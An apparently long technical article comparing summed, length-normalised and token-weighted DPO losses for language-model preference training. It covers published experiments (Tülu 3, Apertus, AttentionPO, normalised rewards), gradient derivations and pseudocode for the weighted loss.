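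The observation is sound, but the shortcut doesn't follow directly from it. In offline training the rejected completion is fixed, so the policy can't shorten it and can only change the probabilities of its tokens, including the end token. The loss lowers the probability of ending where the rejected completion ended, with a larger coefficient when that completion is shorter. That discourages short answers. The policy could still make the rejected tokens less likely by raising the probability of stopping before them, but moving that probability to any other token would work just as well. The argument is stronger for training in rounds, where the policy writes new completions that a judge then ranks, because the lengths of the rejected completions then depend on the policy.

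Gupta and colleagues list LN-DPO among the methods that divide by length, but their formal argument concerns losses without a reference model, and adding one removes much of the argument's basis. Suppose that the policy and the reference model both give a 50-token text an average log-probability of −1.0 per token and a 200-token text an average of −0.8. Under SimPO with $\beta = 2.5$, the longer text starts with an advantage of 0.5. Under length-normalised DPO, both average log-ratios are zero, so the longer text has no advantage.

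A length advantage can return during training if the policy changes log-probabilities more at some positions than at others. Suppose it lowers the log-probability of each of the first 20 tokens of a rejected answer by 0.1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average log-ratio is −0.04 if the answer has 50 tokens and −0.08 if it has 25, so the shorter version gets a lower score in the loss. The reference model cancels a trend that both models share, but not one that only the policy develops.

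*REFA* addresses this by penalising the probability of ending a completion, multiplied by the number of tokens by which the completion falls short of a target length. Gupta and colleagues set the target to the length of the longest response to the same prompt. If the longest has 200 tokens, the penalty for ending a 50-token response is $150\lambda$ times the probability of the end token, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The penalty applies to good responses as well as bad ones, so when the best response is the shortest, it pushes down the probability of stopping at the right place.

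## What experiments show about length normalisation

Published comparisons disagree about whether dividing by length improves DPO. In the most influential one, the length-normalised loss did better, but the experimenters tried six settings of it and only one of the summed loss.

### The Tülu 3 comparison

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned the Llama 3.1 base models into assistants. To choose a preference loss, they trained an early SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback in several ways and averaged each resulting model's scores over their development benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 is only one of the twelve benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. Before this training, the checkpoint averaged 55.7.

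| Loss | $\beta$ | Learning rate | Epochs | Batch size | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 | 128 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 10 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 | 128 | 52.9 |
| Summed DPO | 0.1 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 32 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 32 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 10 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
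| Length-normalised DPO | 15 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 32 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 32 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 | 32 | 57.3 |

Lambert and colleagues chose length-normalised DPO because it was the only loss that improved on the starting checkpoint, but only two of its six runs did so. Four of the six used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs as the DPO run that summed log-probabilities. The best of those four scored half a point higher than the summed run and the same as the starting checkpoint.

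The winning run differs from the one that scored 53.4 only in training for one epoch instead of three. That change raised the score by 3.9 points, nearly twice the winning run's 2.1-point lead over summed DPO. The comparison doesn't include a one-epoch run of summed DPO, so shorter training could account for the whole lead.

The values of $\beta$ don't match either. UltraFeedback's chosen and rejected completions average 269 and 235 tokens, according to *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*. At those lengths, a summed $\beta$ of 0.1 corresponds to a length-normalised $\beta$ of about 25, well above the largest value in the table. The three-epoch runs at the higher learning rate improved steadily as $\beta$ rose from 2 to 15, so the low values probably let the policy move too far from the reference model.

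The final Tülu 3 recipe uses $\beta = 5$, one epoch and a batch size of 128, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the 8B model and $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for the 70B model. The experiments that support the choice of loss used an earlier checkpoint and different, much smaller preference data than the final models, which were trained on mixes of 271,409 and 334,302 pairs.

### Adoption in open models

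Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, describe Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models from a Swiss collaboration led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. They used a length-normalised loss, for which they cite Tülu 3, only on the 70B model. At both sizes they wanted to use online DPO, in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt, a judge model scores them, and the best and worst become a training pair. On the 70B model, online DPO alone led to short, brittle answers, so after sweeps and ablations they put a stage of ordinary, offline DPO before it.

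The offline stage used length-normalised DPO with $\beta = 25$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, for one epoch in batches of 128. Its 245,898 pairs came from a pool of 24 models with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters, and each pair matched the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one. The later online stage used $\beta = 0.1$. Xu and colleagues call its loss simply the DPO loss, and 0.1 is the usual value for the summed version.

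The released 70B model went through both stages. The released 8B model skipped the offline stage, which used length normalisation, and instead had a final round of training on the project's charter of values. Preference training raised the average on the development benchmarks from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70B model and from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8B model. Because the gains are similar, they provide little evidence about the effect of length normalisation, though the offline stage may still have been necessary at 70B.

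The Apertus settings also differ from those for Tülu 3's 70B model. Apertus uses a $\beta$ and a learning rate that are each five times as large, but the same batch size, warm-up and number of epochs.

*Limite 1B* and Chen and colleagues' OLMo 2 runs used settings closer to Tülu 3's, with the same $\beta$ of 5. Several groups may have copied a recipe that worked, so their use of the length-normalised loss isn't independent evidence that it beats summed DPO.

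### Raw and length-controlled win rates

The remaining comparisons rely on judges that tend to favour long answers, so their results depend partly on how each benchmark treats length. AlpacaEval 2's judge compares each answer with a GPT-4 model's answer, and the raw win rate is the average of these judgements.

The length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, comes from a logistic regression on the same judgements. The regression models the judge's preference using the identity of the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. It then predicts the win rate with the length term set to zero. For example, if a model is as good as the baseline but its extra length adds 0.8 to the log-odds of winning, its raw win rate is 69% and its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

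The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's length bias, but a model can score well on it and still write very long answers. Finding out whether a training method shortens answers requires counting tokens. When token counts are missing and the judge favours longer answers, a raw win rate below the length-controlled one suggests that the model's answers are shorter than the baseline's.

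### A result against normalisation

The clearest negative result comes from an ablation in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*. The paper's method, AttentionPO, weights each token by the attention it receives when the model judges the two answers. The standard version multiplies the weighted average of the log-ratios by the number of tokens, so the total weight matches that of summed DPO. The ablation drops this factor, which makes the loss length-normalised.

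Both versions started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained on about 60,000 pairs of answers that the model itself had written and a separate reward model had ranked. The standard version used $\beta = 0.005$, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and one epoch. The length-normalised version used a higher $\beta$ of 2.0 because dividing by length makes the margin smaller. The answers average about 361 tokens, so the equivalent $\beta$ would be $0.005 \times 361 \approx 1.8$, close to the value used.

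In the table below, MT-Bench is a score from 1 to 10 that a language model gives to answers in two-turn conversations, and ArenaHard is a raw win rate.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.6 | 32.6 | 6.78 | 37.6 |
| Summed DPO | 49.0 | 44.7 | 6.73 | 54.0 |
| AttentionPO | 60.8 | 58.3 | 7.19 | 52.1 |
| AttentionPO, length-normalised | 62.0 | 55.7 | 6.79 | 44.6 |

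Length normalisation raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.2 points but lowered every other score, including ArenaHard by 7.5 points. Three evaluations of the standard AttentionPO model gave a 95% confidence interval of ±0.7 points on ArenaHard, so evaluation noise can't explain the drop. A different training seed might have given a different result, though.

The normalised model probably writes shorter answers, since its raw win rate is 6.3 points below its length-controlled one, compared with a gap of 2.5 points for standard AttentionPO. This has to be inferred because the paper's table of answer lengths doesn't include the normalised model. Shorter answers could lower its ArenaHard win rate if the judge favours longer ones, but length is unlikely to explain the result fully. SimPO's answers on ArenaHard averaged 505 tokens, compared with 553 for AttentionPO, yet SimPO had the higher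 win rate, 54.9%.

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* offers a different, speculative explanation. The original objective maximises the total reward of an answer, and dividing by length replaces this with the average reward per token. If that mismatch were enough to cause the damage, other losses that divide by length should also do badly. SimPO, which divides by length, has the lowest MT-Bench score in the study but one of the highest on ArenaHard, where normalised AttentionPO did worst. In the Tülu 3 comparison, length-normalised runs ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, so the result depends heavily on the other settings.

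For two completions of 400 tokens, a summed $\beta$ of 0.005 and a length-normalised $\beta$ of 2.0 give the same loss, so any harm from normalisation must come from completions of other lengths. At 1,000 tokens, the average token's initial coefficient is only 40% of what it would be without normalisation. ArenaHard's questions need long answers, and weaker training on long examples may be why the model did worse there. The ablation doesn't test this explanation, or whether plain DPO, without attention weights, would be affected the same way.

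### Adding a penalty on total probability

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, had better results with the length-normalised loss, but they also added a penalty to it. Write $\bar\pi(y \mid x)$ for the exponential of a completion's average log-probability per token. The penalty on a pair is

$$\lambda\left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2.$$

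The penalty addresses likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the chosen completion falls while the margin grows. Dividing by length doesn't prevent this. If the average log-probability of both completions falls by 0.5, the length-normalised margin stays the same, but the penalty rises from zero to $0.25\lambda$.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the largest value that Im and colleagues tried, that is 0.025. The same fall makes each 200-token completion $e^{100}$ times less likely, so the penalty is light. Im and colleagues describe the penalty as conserving the total probability of the pair, but this is imprecise, because $\bar\pi$ is an average over tokens and not the probability of a completion.

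They trained three models on UltraFeedback for one epoch each and made two comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Each cell below gives the raw win rate, then the length-controlled win rate.

| Comparison and loss | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main: summed DPO | 18.1; 23.7 | 24.2; 21.7 | 8.1; 9.0 |
| Main: length-normalised with penalty | 20.1; 25.5 | 27.6; 25.0 | 11.8; 9.9 |
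| Ablation: length-normalised, no penalty | 16.5; 20.2 | 30.6; 28.5 | 8.8; 7.3 |
| Ablation: length-normalised with penalty | 18.2; 22.1 | 31.8; 29.4 | 9.2; 8.0 |

The penalty improved every model's score in the ablation, by 0.7 to 1.9 points on the length-controlled measure. The effect of normalisation alone is harder to determine, because the penalised loss has different scores in the two comparisons. The gap of almost seven points on Llama between summed DPO (21.7) and the unpenalised loss (28.5) therefore cannot be attributed to normalisation alone. The same calculation for Mistral would show a drop of 3.5 points.

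A safer estimate subtracts the penalty's contribution from the full method's gain over summed DPO, with each difference taken within a single comparison. The remaining gain on the length-controlled measure is about −0.1 points for Mistral, 2.3 for Llama and 0.2 for OLMo. On the raw measure it is 0.3, 2.1 and 3.2 respectively. This estimate assumes that whatever changed between the two comparisons affected both losses equally, and the raw scores have standard errors of about one point. The results suggest a real gain on Llama and little or none on Mistral.

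These results show no sign that the full method shortens answers. On Mistral and Llama, the gap between the raw and length-controlled win rates is almost the same as for summed DPO. On OLMo, the raw win rate rose by 3.7 points and the length-controlled win rate by 0.9, which suggests that answers became longer.

The penalised, length-normalised loss preserved general abilities better than summed DPO. Im and colleagues tested the models on seven benchmarks of knowledge and common-sense reasoning. Relative to the starting models, summed DPO changed the average score by −2.8 points on Mistral, −3.3 on Llama and −1.6 on OLMo, while the penalised, length-normalised loss changed it by −1.0, +3.0 and +0.7. These results don't show how much of the difference comes from the penalty and how much from dividing by length.

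Im and colleagues also added the penalty to SimPO. SimPO and the version with a reference model then both divide by length and include the penalty, so comparing them is a fairly close test of the effect of keeping the reference model. The two were within a point of each other on length-controlled win rate for Mistral and Llama. On OLMo, the version with a reference model led by 1.2 points and did far better on the general benchmarks, where penalised SimPO lost 4.8 points.

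The paper's reward accuracies are less useful for judging division by length. Im and colleagues scored every model with a length-normalised implicit reward, including those trained with the summed loss. They list an accuracy of 94.28% for the full method on Mistral and UltraFeedback, which is identical to its win rate on AlpacaEval 1, but a second table gives 83.28% for the same penalty strength. One of the two accuracies is probably a copying error.

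### Beta, learning rate and the length gap

The tuning in this study was also unequal. Im and colleagues searched nine combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate for summed DPO, but 36 combinations for the penalised loss because it also has $\lambda$ to tune. They chose among the combinations by win rate on AlpacaEval 1, which has no length control.

The next table gives the equivalent summed value for each length-normalised $\beta$, using average lengths of 252 tokens for UltraFeedback and 361 for the AttentionPO data. The conversion is approximate for Mistral and OLMo, whose tokenisers split text differently. The baseline in the AttentionPO row is the version without normalisation.

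| Comparison | Baseline $\beta$ | Length-normalised $\beta$, converted | Baseline learning rate | Length-normalised learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, best run | 0.1 | 0.020 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| AttentionPO | 0.005 | 0.006 | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.03 | 0.004 | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.01 | 0.012 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
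| OLMo-7B-SFT | 0.03 | 0.012 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |

Only the AttentionPO ablation uses the same $\beta$ and learning rate with and without normalisation, and normalisation did worse there than in any of the other experiments. In all three of Im and colleagues' comparisons, the winning loss trained with about three times the learning rate of summed DPO. This difference doesn't make the comparison unfair, because both losses could have used either rate. The length-normalised loss may tolerate larger steps, or the penalty may stabilise training.

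The searches also covered too narrow a range to show which loss is better when both are well tuned. The selected $\beta$ for summed DPO was the lowest on the grid for every model, and the selected learning rate for the full method was always the highest. Better settings for both may lie outside the grid.

The data might also explain part of the disagreement. The favourable results come from UltraFeedback, where the chosen completions are on average 34 tokens longer than the rejected ones. In the AttentionPO data, the chosen completions are on average 9 tokens shorter, so length affects the summed loss less and normalisation has less to correct. However, individual pairs can have large length gaps even when the average gap is small, and the studies also differ in their starting models.

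Lu and colleagues' two subsets of UltraFeedback, one with longer chosen completions and the other with shorter ones, would allow a direct test. One would train models with both losses on each subset, using matched $\beta$ and the same choice of learning rates and epochs, and count the tokens in their answers as well as their wins.

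## Giving each token its own weight

A token-weighted DPO loss multiplies each token's log-ratio by a separate weight before adding them up. It can therefore push harder on a wrong digit than on the comma after it, which neither summed nor length-normalised DPO can do.

### The general loss

As before, let $h_{w,t}$ and $h_{l,t}$ be the log-ratios of the supervised tokens in the chosen and rejected completions, and write $\omega_{w,t}, \omega_{l,t} \ge 0$ for their weights. The margin becomes

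$$m_\omega = \beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \omega_{w,t}\, h_{w,t} - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \omega_{l,t}\, h_{l,t}\right],$$

and the loss on a pair is still $-\log\sigma(m_\omega)$. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, wrote several earlier losses in this form. Their list gives SimPO the weight $1/T$, but on log-ratios that weight defines length-normalised DPO, since SimPO has no reference model and adds a fixed margin.

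A set of weights involves two separate choices. The total weight, $\Omega = \sum_t \omega_t$, determines how strongly a completion counts. The spread, $\omega_t/\Omega$, determines which of its tokens count most. If $\bar h$ is the average log-ratio under that spread, then

$$m_\omega = \beta\,\big(\Omega_w \bar h_w - \Omega_l \bar h_l\big).$$

The table gives the total weights for a pair with 200 chosen and 50 rejected tokens.

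| Loss | Weight on a token | Total, 200 tokens | Total, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed DPO | 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Length-normalised DPO | $1/T$ | 1 | 1 |
| SamPO | 1 on 50 random tokens per completion, otherwise 0 | 50 | 50 |
| LD-DPO, $\rho = 0.5$ | 1 for the first 50 tokens, then 0.5 | 125 | 50 |
| Token selection, keeping 30% | 1 if selected, otherwise 0 | 60 | 15 |
| Position decay, $\gamma = 0.98$ | $\gamma^{t-1}$ | 49 | 32 |
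| AttentionPO | $T$ times the token's share of attention | 200 | 50 |
| OTPO | depends on similarity to tokens in the other completion | 50 | 50 |

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) uses token selection, training only on tokens picked by an estimated reward. Position decay comes from D²PO, which Shao and colleagues published in 2025. In OTPO, Li and colleagues' method, the token weights in each completion add up to the length of the shorter completion.

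Position decay changes a completion's total weight as well as how that weight is spread across its tokens. The powers of 0.98 never add up to more than 50, so the longer completion has only 1.5 times the total weight of the shorter one instead of four times. If position decay beats summed DPO, the reason could be the emphasis on early tokens or this partial correction for length. Rescaling the decaying weights to average one in each completion would separate the two effects.

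### What a weight does to the gradient

With the weights held constant, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-m_\omega)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \omega_{w,t}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \omega_{l,t}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\right].$$

A token's coefficient is $\beta\,\sigma(-m_\omega)\,\omega_t$. The weight $\omega_t$ multiplies that token's gradient directly and also enters the margin $m_\omega$, which determines the factor $\sigma(-m_\omega)$ shared by all tokens in the pair.

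In a small example with $\beta = 1$, the chosen response has token log-ratios of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0.2, with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 3. The rejected response has log-ratios of −0.2 and −0.4, with weights of 0.5 each. The margin is 1.3 and the common factor is 0.214. If the fourth chosen token had a weight of 1, the margin would be 0.9 and the factor 0.289. Tripling that token's weight raises its coefficient from 0.289 to 0.642, a factor of 2.2, and reduces every other token's coefficient by about a quarter.

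The second effect changes sign with the log-ratio. If the fourth token's log-ratio had moved the wrong way, to −0.2, tripling the token's weight would have lowered the margin from 0.5 to 0.1 and increased the push on every token in the pair. All log-ratios are zero at the start of training, so only the first effect is present then.

A token with a weight of zero contributes nothing directly to the gradient, but its probability can still change because training on other tokens updates shared parameters. The token also remains part of the context for later tokens.

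Weighting a whole pair differs from weighting its tokens. If a developer trusts one pair three times as much as the others and multiplies its loss by 3, its gradient is three times as large at every margin. Giving all its tokens a weight of 3 instead is the same as tripling $\beta$ for that pair, which also triples the margin. If the unweighted margin is 2, the factor in front of the token gradients is $3\,\sigma(-2) = 0.358$ under pair weighting and $3\,\sigma(-6) = 0.007$ under token weighting. Both methods give the same gradient at the start of training, because the margin is zero, but the pair's gradient becomes negligible much sooner under token weighting.

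Pair weights and token weights also differ in where training would stop. A pair weight doesn't change the best difference in log-ratios, while a uniform token weight of 3 divides it by three. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) lists weighting individual pairs among methods that adapt $\beta$, but of these two weights, only the token weight does so.

### Holding the weights constant

If gradients flow through the weights, training can lower the loss by changing the weights instead of the policy. In the small pair, the unweighted difference between the two sums is 1.2. Moving all of the chosen completion's weight to its first token and all of the rejected completion's to its second raises the difference to $4 \times 0.3 + 2 \times 0.4 = 2.0$, without changing the policy or the total weights of 4 and 2.

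When a weight depends on the policy, it is easy to miss that the gradient also flows through the weight. Suppose $\omega = 1 + \alpha h$, where $h$ is the policy's current log-ratio. Differentiating $\omega h$ with respect to $h$ gives a coefficient of $1 + 2\alpha h$ instead of the intended $1 + \alpha h$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $h = 0.3$, the coefficient is 1.6 instead of 1.3. Stopping the gradient at the weight restores the intended value. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses weights of a similar form but computes them from a separate policy that has already finished DPO training, so they are constants.

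Zhao and colleagues deliberately break the rule by training a small network through the loss to assign the weights. They rescale the weights to average one in each completion because, they argue, the network could otherwise reduce the loss by shrinking all the weights to zero. Shrinking the weights lowers the loss only on pairs with a negative margin. On pairs that the policy already orders correctly, it raises the loss towards 0.693, and the network could trivially lower the loss by making the weights larger. Rescaling prevents both, but it still allows the kind of shift within a completion that raised the difference from 1.2 to 2.0.

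The weights must also apply equally to the policy and the reference model. Suppose the two models are identical and give every token in the small pair a probability of 0.5. If the weights multiply only the policy's log-probabilities, the chosen completion starts with a score of $(6 - 4) \times (-0.693) = -1.386$ and the rejected one with $(1 - 2) \times (-0.693) = 0.693$. The weights alone therefore create a margin of $-2.08\beta$ before any training. If the weights multiply the log-ratios instead, the loss starts at 0.693 whatever the weights are, so the usual check on the first logged loss still works.

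### Weighting and dividing

A token-weighted loss can also divide by length, and then the choice of divisor matters. The table shows four rules applied to the small pair. The last three columns give each token's coefficient before multiplying by the common factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$.

| Rule | Chosen score | Rejected score | Difference | First three chosen tokens | Fourth chosen token | Rejected tokens |
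|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights, divided by token count | 0.150 | −0.300 | 0.450 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Weighted and summed | 1.000 | −0.300 | 1.300 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Weighted, divided by token count | 0.250 | −0.150 | 0.400 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Weighted, divided by the sum of weights | 0.167 | −0.300 | 0.467 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both rejected tokens have a weight of 0.5, so dividing by the sum of the weights cancels it, and their score and coefficients are the same as with no weights. Dividing by the token count instead keeps the 0.5, so the rejected completion has a total weight of 0.5 and the chosen one 1.5.

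Dividing by the sum of the weights is right when they only set the relative importance of tokens within one completion, because it removes their arbitrary overall level. If that level is meant to matter, for instance because a developer wants rejected completions to have less influence on training, the divisor has to be the token count.

Rescaling token weights can erase their overall level even when the loss sums over tokens without dividing. Zhao and colleagues rescale the weights to average one in each completion before summing, so a uniform weight of 0.5 would become 1. The attention weights in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* also average one. A developer who also wants a side weight has to apply it after the rescaling.

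In pseudocode, the full loss is short:

Each array has one row per completion and one column per token. The `mask` array is 1 for supervised tokens and 0 for all others.

score(policy_logp, ref_logp, weight, mask, divisor):
    log_ratio = policy_logp - stop_gradient(ref_logp)
    log_ratio = where(mask == 1, log_ratio, 0)
    w = where(mask == 1, stop_gradient(weight), 0)
    total = sum_over_tokens(w * log_ratio)

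    if divisor == "none":     return total
    if divisor == "tokens":   return total / sum_over_tokens(mask)
    if divisor == "weights":  return total / sum_over_tokens(w)

loss(chosen, rejected, beta, divisor):
    margin = beta * (score(chosen, divisor) - score(rejected, divisor))
    return average_over_pairs(-log_sigmoid(margin))
```

With every weight equal to one, "none" gives summed DPO and the other two settings give length-normalised DPO. The small pair is a good test of the code: the three settings should return differences of 1.3, 0.40 and 0.467. The code selects with the mask instead of multiplying by it because padding can hold infinite values, and zero times infinity is NaN. The weights also need the same alignment as the log-probabilities. A language model's output at one position predicts the next token, so an array that is off by one gives the comma the weight meant for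 the digit.

### What equal weights already allow

DPO can learn different values for different tokens, although papers on token weights often say that it treats all tokens as equally important. That description is true of the coefficients in its gradient. *From r to Q*, by Rafailov and colleagues, shows that a language model trained with the ordinary DPO loss can represent any token-level reward function, up to a change that leaves the optimal policy the same.

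The permitted change adds $\Phi(\text{text after the token}) - \Phi(\text{text before it})$ to each token's reward, where $\Phi$ is any function of the text so far. In the toy prompt with completions A, BC and BD, the tokens B, C and D could have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Setting $\Phi$ to 5 after B, and to zero at the start and at the end, changes these to 5, −4 and −3. The totals for BC and BD are still 1 and 2, so the preferences and the optimal policy stay the same, even though B's reward has gone from zero to the largest of the three.

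*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* assumes that a response's reward is a linear combination of token rewards and concludes that DPO gives the best estimate of them. Many sets of token rewards fit the same preferences, so DPO can identify only one of them. In that set, each token's reward is its log-ratio, which measures how much the token changes the expected outcome. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and defend the log-ratio as reproducible for a given policy and reference model.

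Unlike equal weights, unequal weights generally make the totals depend on the choice of $\Phi$. For example, if the second token counts double, the two versions above give BC scores of 2 and −3. So a large reward alone is no reason to give a token more weight. Unequal weights need another justification, such as noise in some log-ratios or too little data to work out which tokens mattered.

### Deriving the weighted loss

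*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* tries to derive the weighted loss from a penalised objective, as the 2023 paper did for DPO. It starts by multiplying each token's log-ratio $h_t$ in the penalty by its weight:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\omega_t\, h_t\Big].$$

Next, it defines a weighted log-probability, $\log\tilde\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \omega_t \log\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, and likewise $\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is now $\beta\log(\tilde\pi/\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which has the same form as in the original derivation. Repeating the original steps gives

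$$\tilde\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving for the reward and taking the difference between two completions cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves the weighted loss.

The weak step is the minimisation. In the original derivation, the average over $\pi$ of $\log(\pi/\pi^*)$ is a KL divergence, so it is smallest when the two distributions are equal. Here the average is still over $\pi$, but the logarithm contains $\tilde\pi$, so it isn't a KL divergence. In general, $\tilde\pi$ isn't a distribution either. In the toy prompt, the reference model writes A and B with probability 0.5 each, and after B it writes C with probability 0.6 and D with 0.4. If the first token has weight 1 and the second weight 2, the weighted probabilities of A, BC and BD are 0.5, $0.5 \times 0.6^2 = 0.18$ and $0.5 \times 0.4^2 = 0.08$, which add up to 0.76 instead of 1.

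The paper calls its solution only "near-optimal". An appendix shows how to rescale $\tilde\pi$ into a proper distribution, but the scaling constant depends on the policy, so including it changes the objective. Another appendix bounds the distance between the near-optimal policy and the true optimum. The bound shrinks to zero as the weights approach one, but it is useless for the weights used in training. In the chosen answers for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the largest attention weight averages 0.0915 and the length averages 357 tokens, so the largest effective weight is about 33. If no token's log-ratio exceeds 1 in absolute value, the bound is roughly 210, although the distance can never exceed 1.

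### When the derivation is exact

The token-level reading of DPO gives a better test. Suppose that each weight depends only on the prompt and the text before the token, $\omega_t = \omega(s_t)$, and is positive. As before, let $q$ of a finished completion be its reward. For an unfinished text $s$, replace $\beta$ in the soft average with $\beta\omega(s)$:

$$q(s) = \beta\,\omega(s)\,\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{q(s,a)/(\beta\omega(s))}.$$

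Working backwards from the end of the text, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta\,\omega(s)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = q(s,a) - q(s).$$

Adding this up over a completion cancels the intermediate values and leaves $r(x,y) - q(x)$. Because $q(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels between the chosen and rejected completions. The weighted loss is therefore exact for such weights, in the same sense as summed DPO.

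Position decay passes this test, because its weight depends only on how many tokens came before. A weight based on the reference model's uncertainty at each position would also pass. Attention weights fail, because the judge reads both finished answers before the method assigns them. Length normalisation also fails, because $T$ is unknown until the completion ends. Rescaling the weights to average one makes them depend on the whole completion, so weights that would otherwise pass can fail. Token selection fails even if it uses only earlier text, because zero weights cause a contradiction between the penalised objective and the loss. With a weight of zero, the objective puts no penalty on how far the policy moves on that token, but the token also contributes nothing directly to the loss gradient that would move it.

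In the toy prompt, with $\beta = 1$, the first token of a response has weight 1 and the second has weight 2 if the weights are not rescaled. Rescaling makes the weights in each response average one, so A's only token keeps weight 1, and the first and second tokens of BC and BD have weights 2/3 and 4/3.

| Completion | Reward | Reference model | Weights 1 and 2, loss and objective agree | Rescaled weights, perfect fit of the loss | Rescaled weights, optimum of the objective |
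|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.500 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.118 |
| BC | 1 | 0.300 | 0.387 | 0.349 | 0.366 |
| BD | 2 | 0.200 | 0.425 | 0.492 | 0.516 |

With the rescaled weights, a policy that fits the preferences perfectly produces the worst completion 16% of the time, instead of the 12% that is optimal under the objective. Rescaling is still useful for controlling the total weight, but the exact derivation no longer holds.

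Zhao and colleagues describe their loss as an approximation. They say the partition functions at each position generally don't cancel, even when the penalty strengths are fixed. This happens because their derivation optimises each position for its immediate reward and ignores the token's effect on what follows. Their starting objective covers the whole completion, and under that objective the partition functions do cancel if the penalties depend only on earlier text.

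Zhu and colleagues keep the partition terms until the end, then drop them because together they form a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. They prove that adding a constant to a pair's margin doesn't change which policy maximises that pair's modelled probability. This is correct for one pair, but training averages over many, and the constant differs between them. It therefore changes each pair's gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ and how training balances the pairs against each other. R-DPO's length penalty is also a constant for each pair, yet it shortened answers.

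### A tighter or a looser penalty

A large weight also has opposite meanings in different derivations. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, it means a stricter penalty, which holds important tokens closer to the reference model, while Zhao and colleagues say it lets a token move further from it.

The algebra supports the stricter reading. Zhao and colleagues define a token's credit as $c_t = \beta/\beta_t$, where $\beta_t$ is the penalty at that position. Their formula for the reward multiplies the log-ratio by $\beta_t$, so the weight in the loss should be $\beta_t/\beta$, or $1/c_t$, but the loss they use has $c_t$ instead. In the toy prompt with weights 1 and 2, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of D over C by $e^{0.5}$, compared with $e$ under summed DPO, so doubling the weight halves the change in log-odds.

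During training, however, the looser reading can be more accurate. In the first step, a token with weight 2 gets twice the gradient it would get with weight 1, so its probability tends to move further than those of its neighbours. The effect of the stricter penalty appears only near the optimum, and with one judgement per pair the loss has no finite optimum. Which tokens end up furthest from the reference model then depends largely on when the developer stops training.

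### TDPO

In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (TDPO), Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) keep every log-ratio at weight one, despite the method's name, and add a term for the whole next-token distribution at each position. They added it because they found that, on film reviews, DPO moved the policy away from the reference model much faster along rejected completions than along chosen ones.

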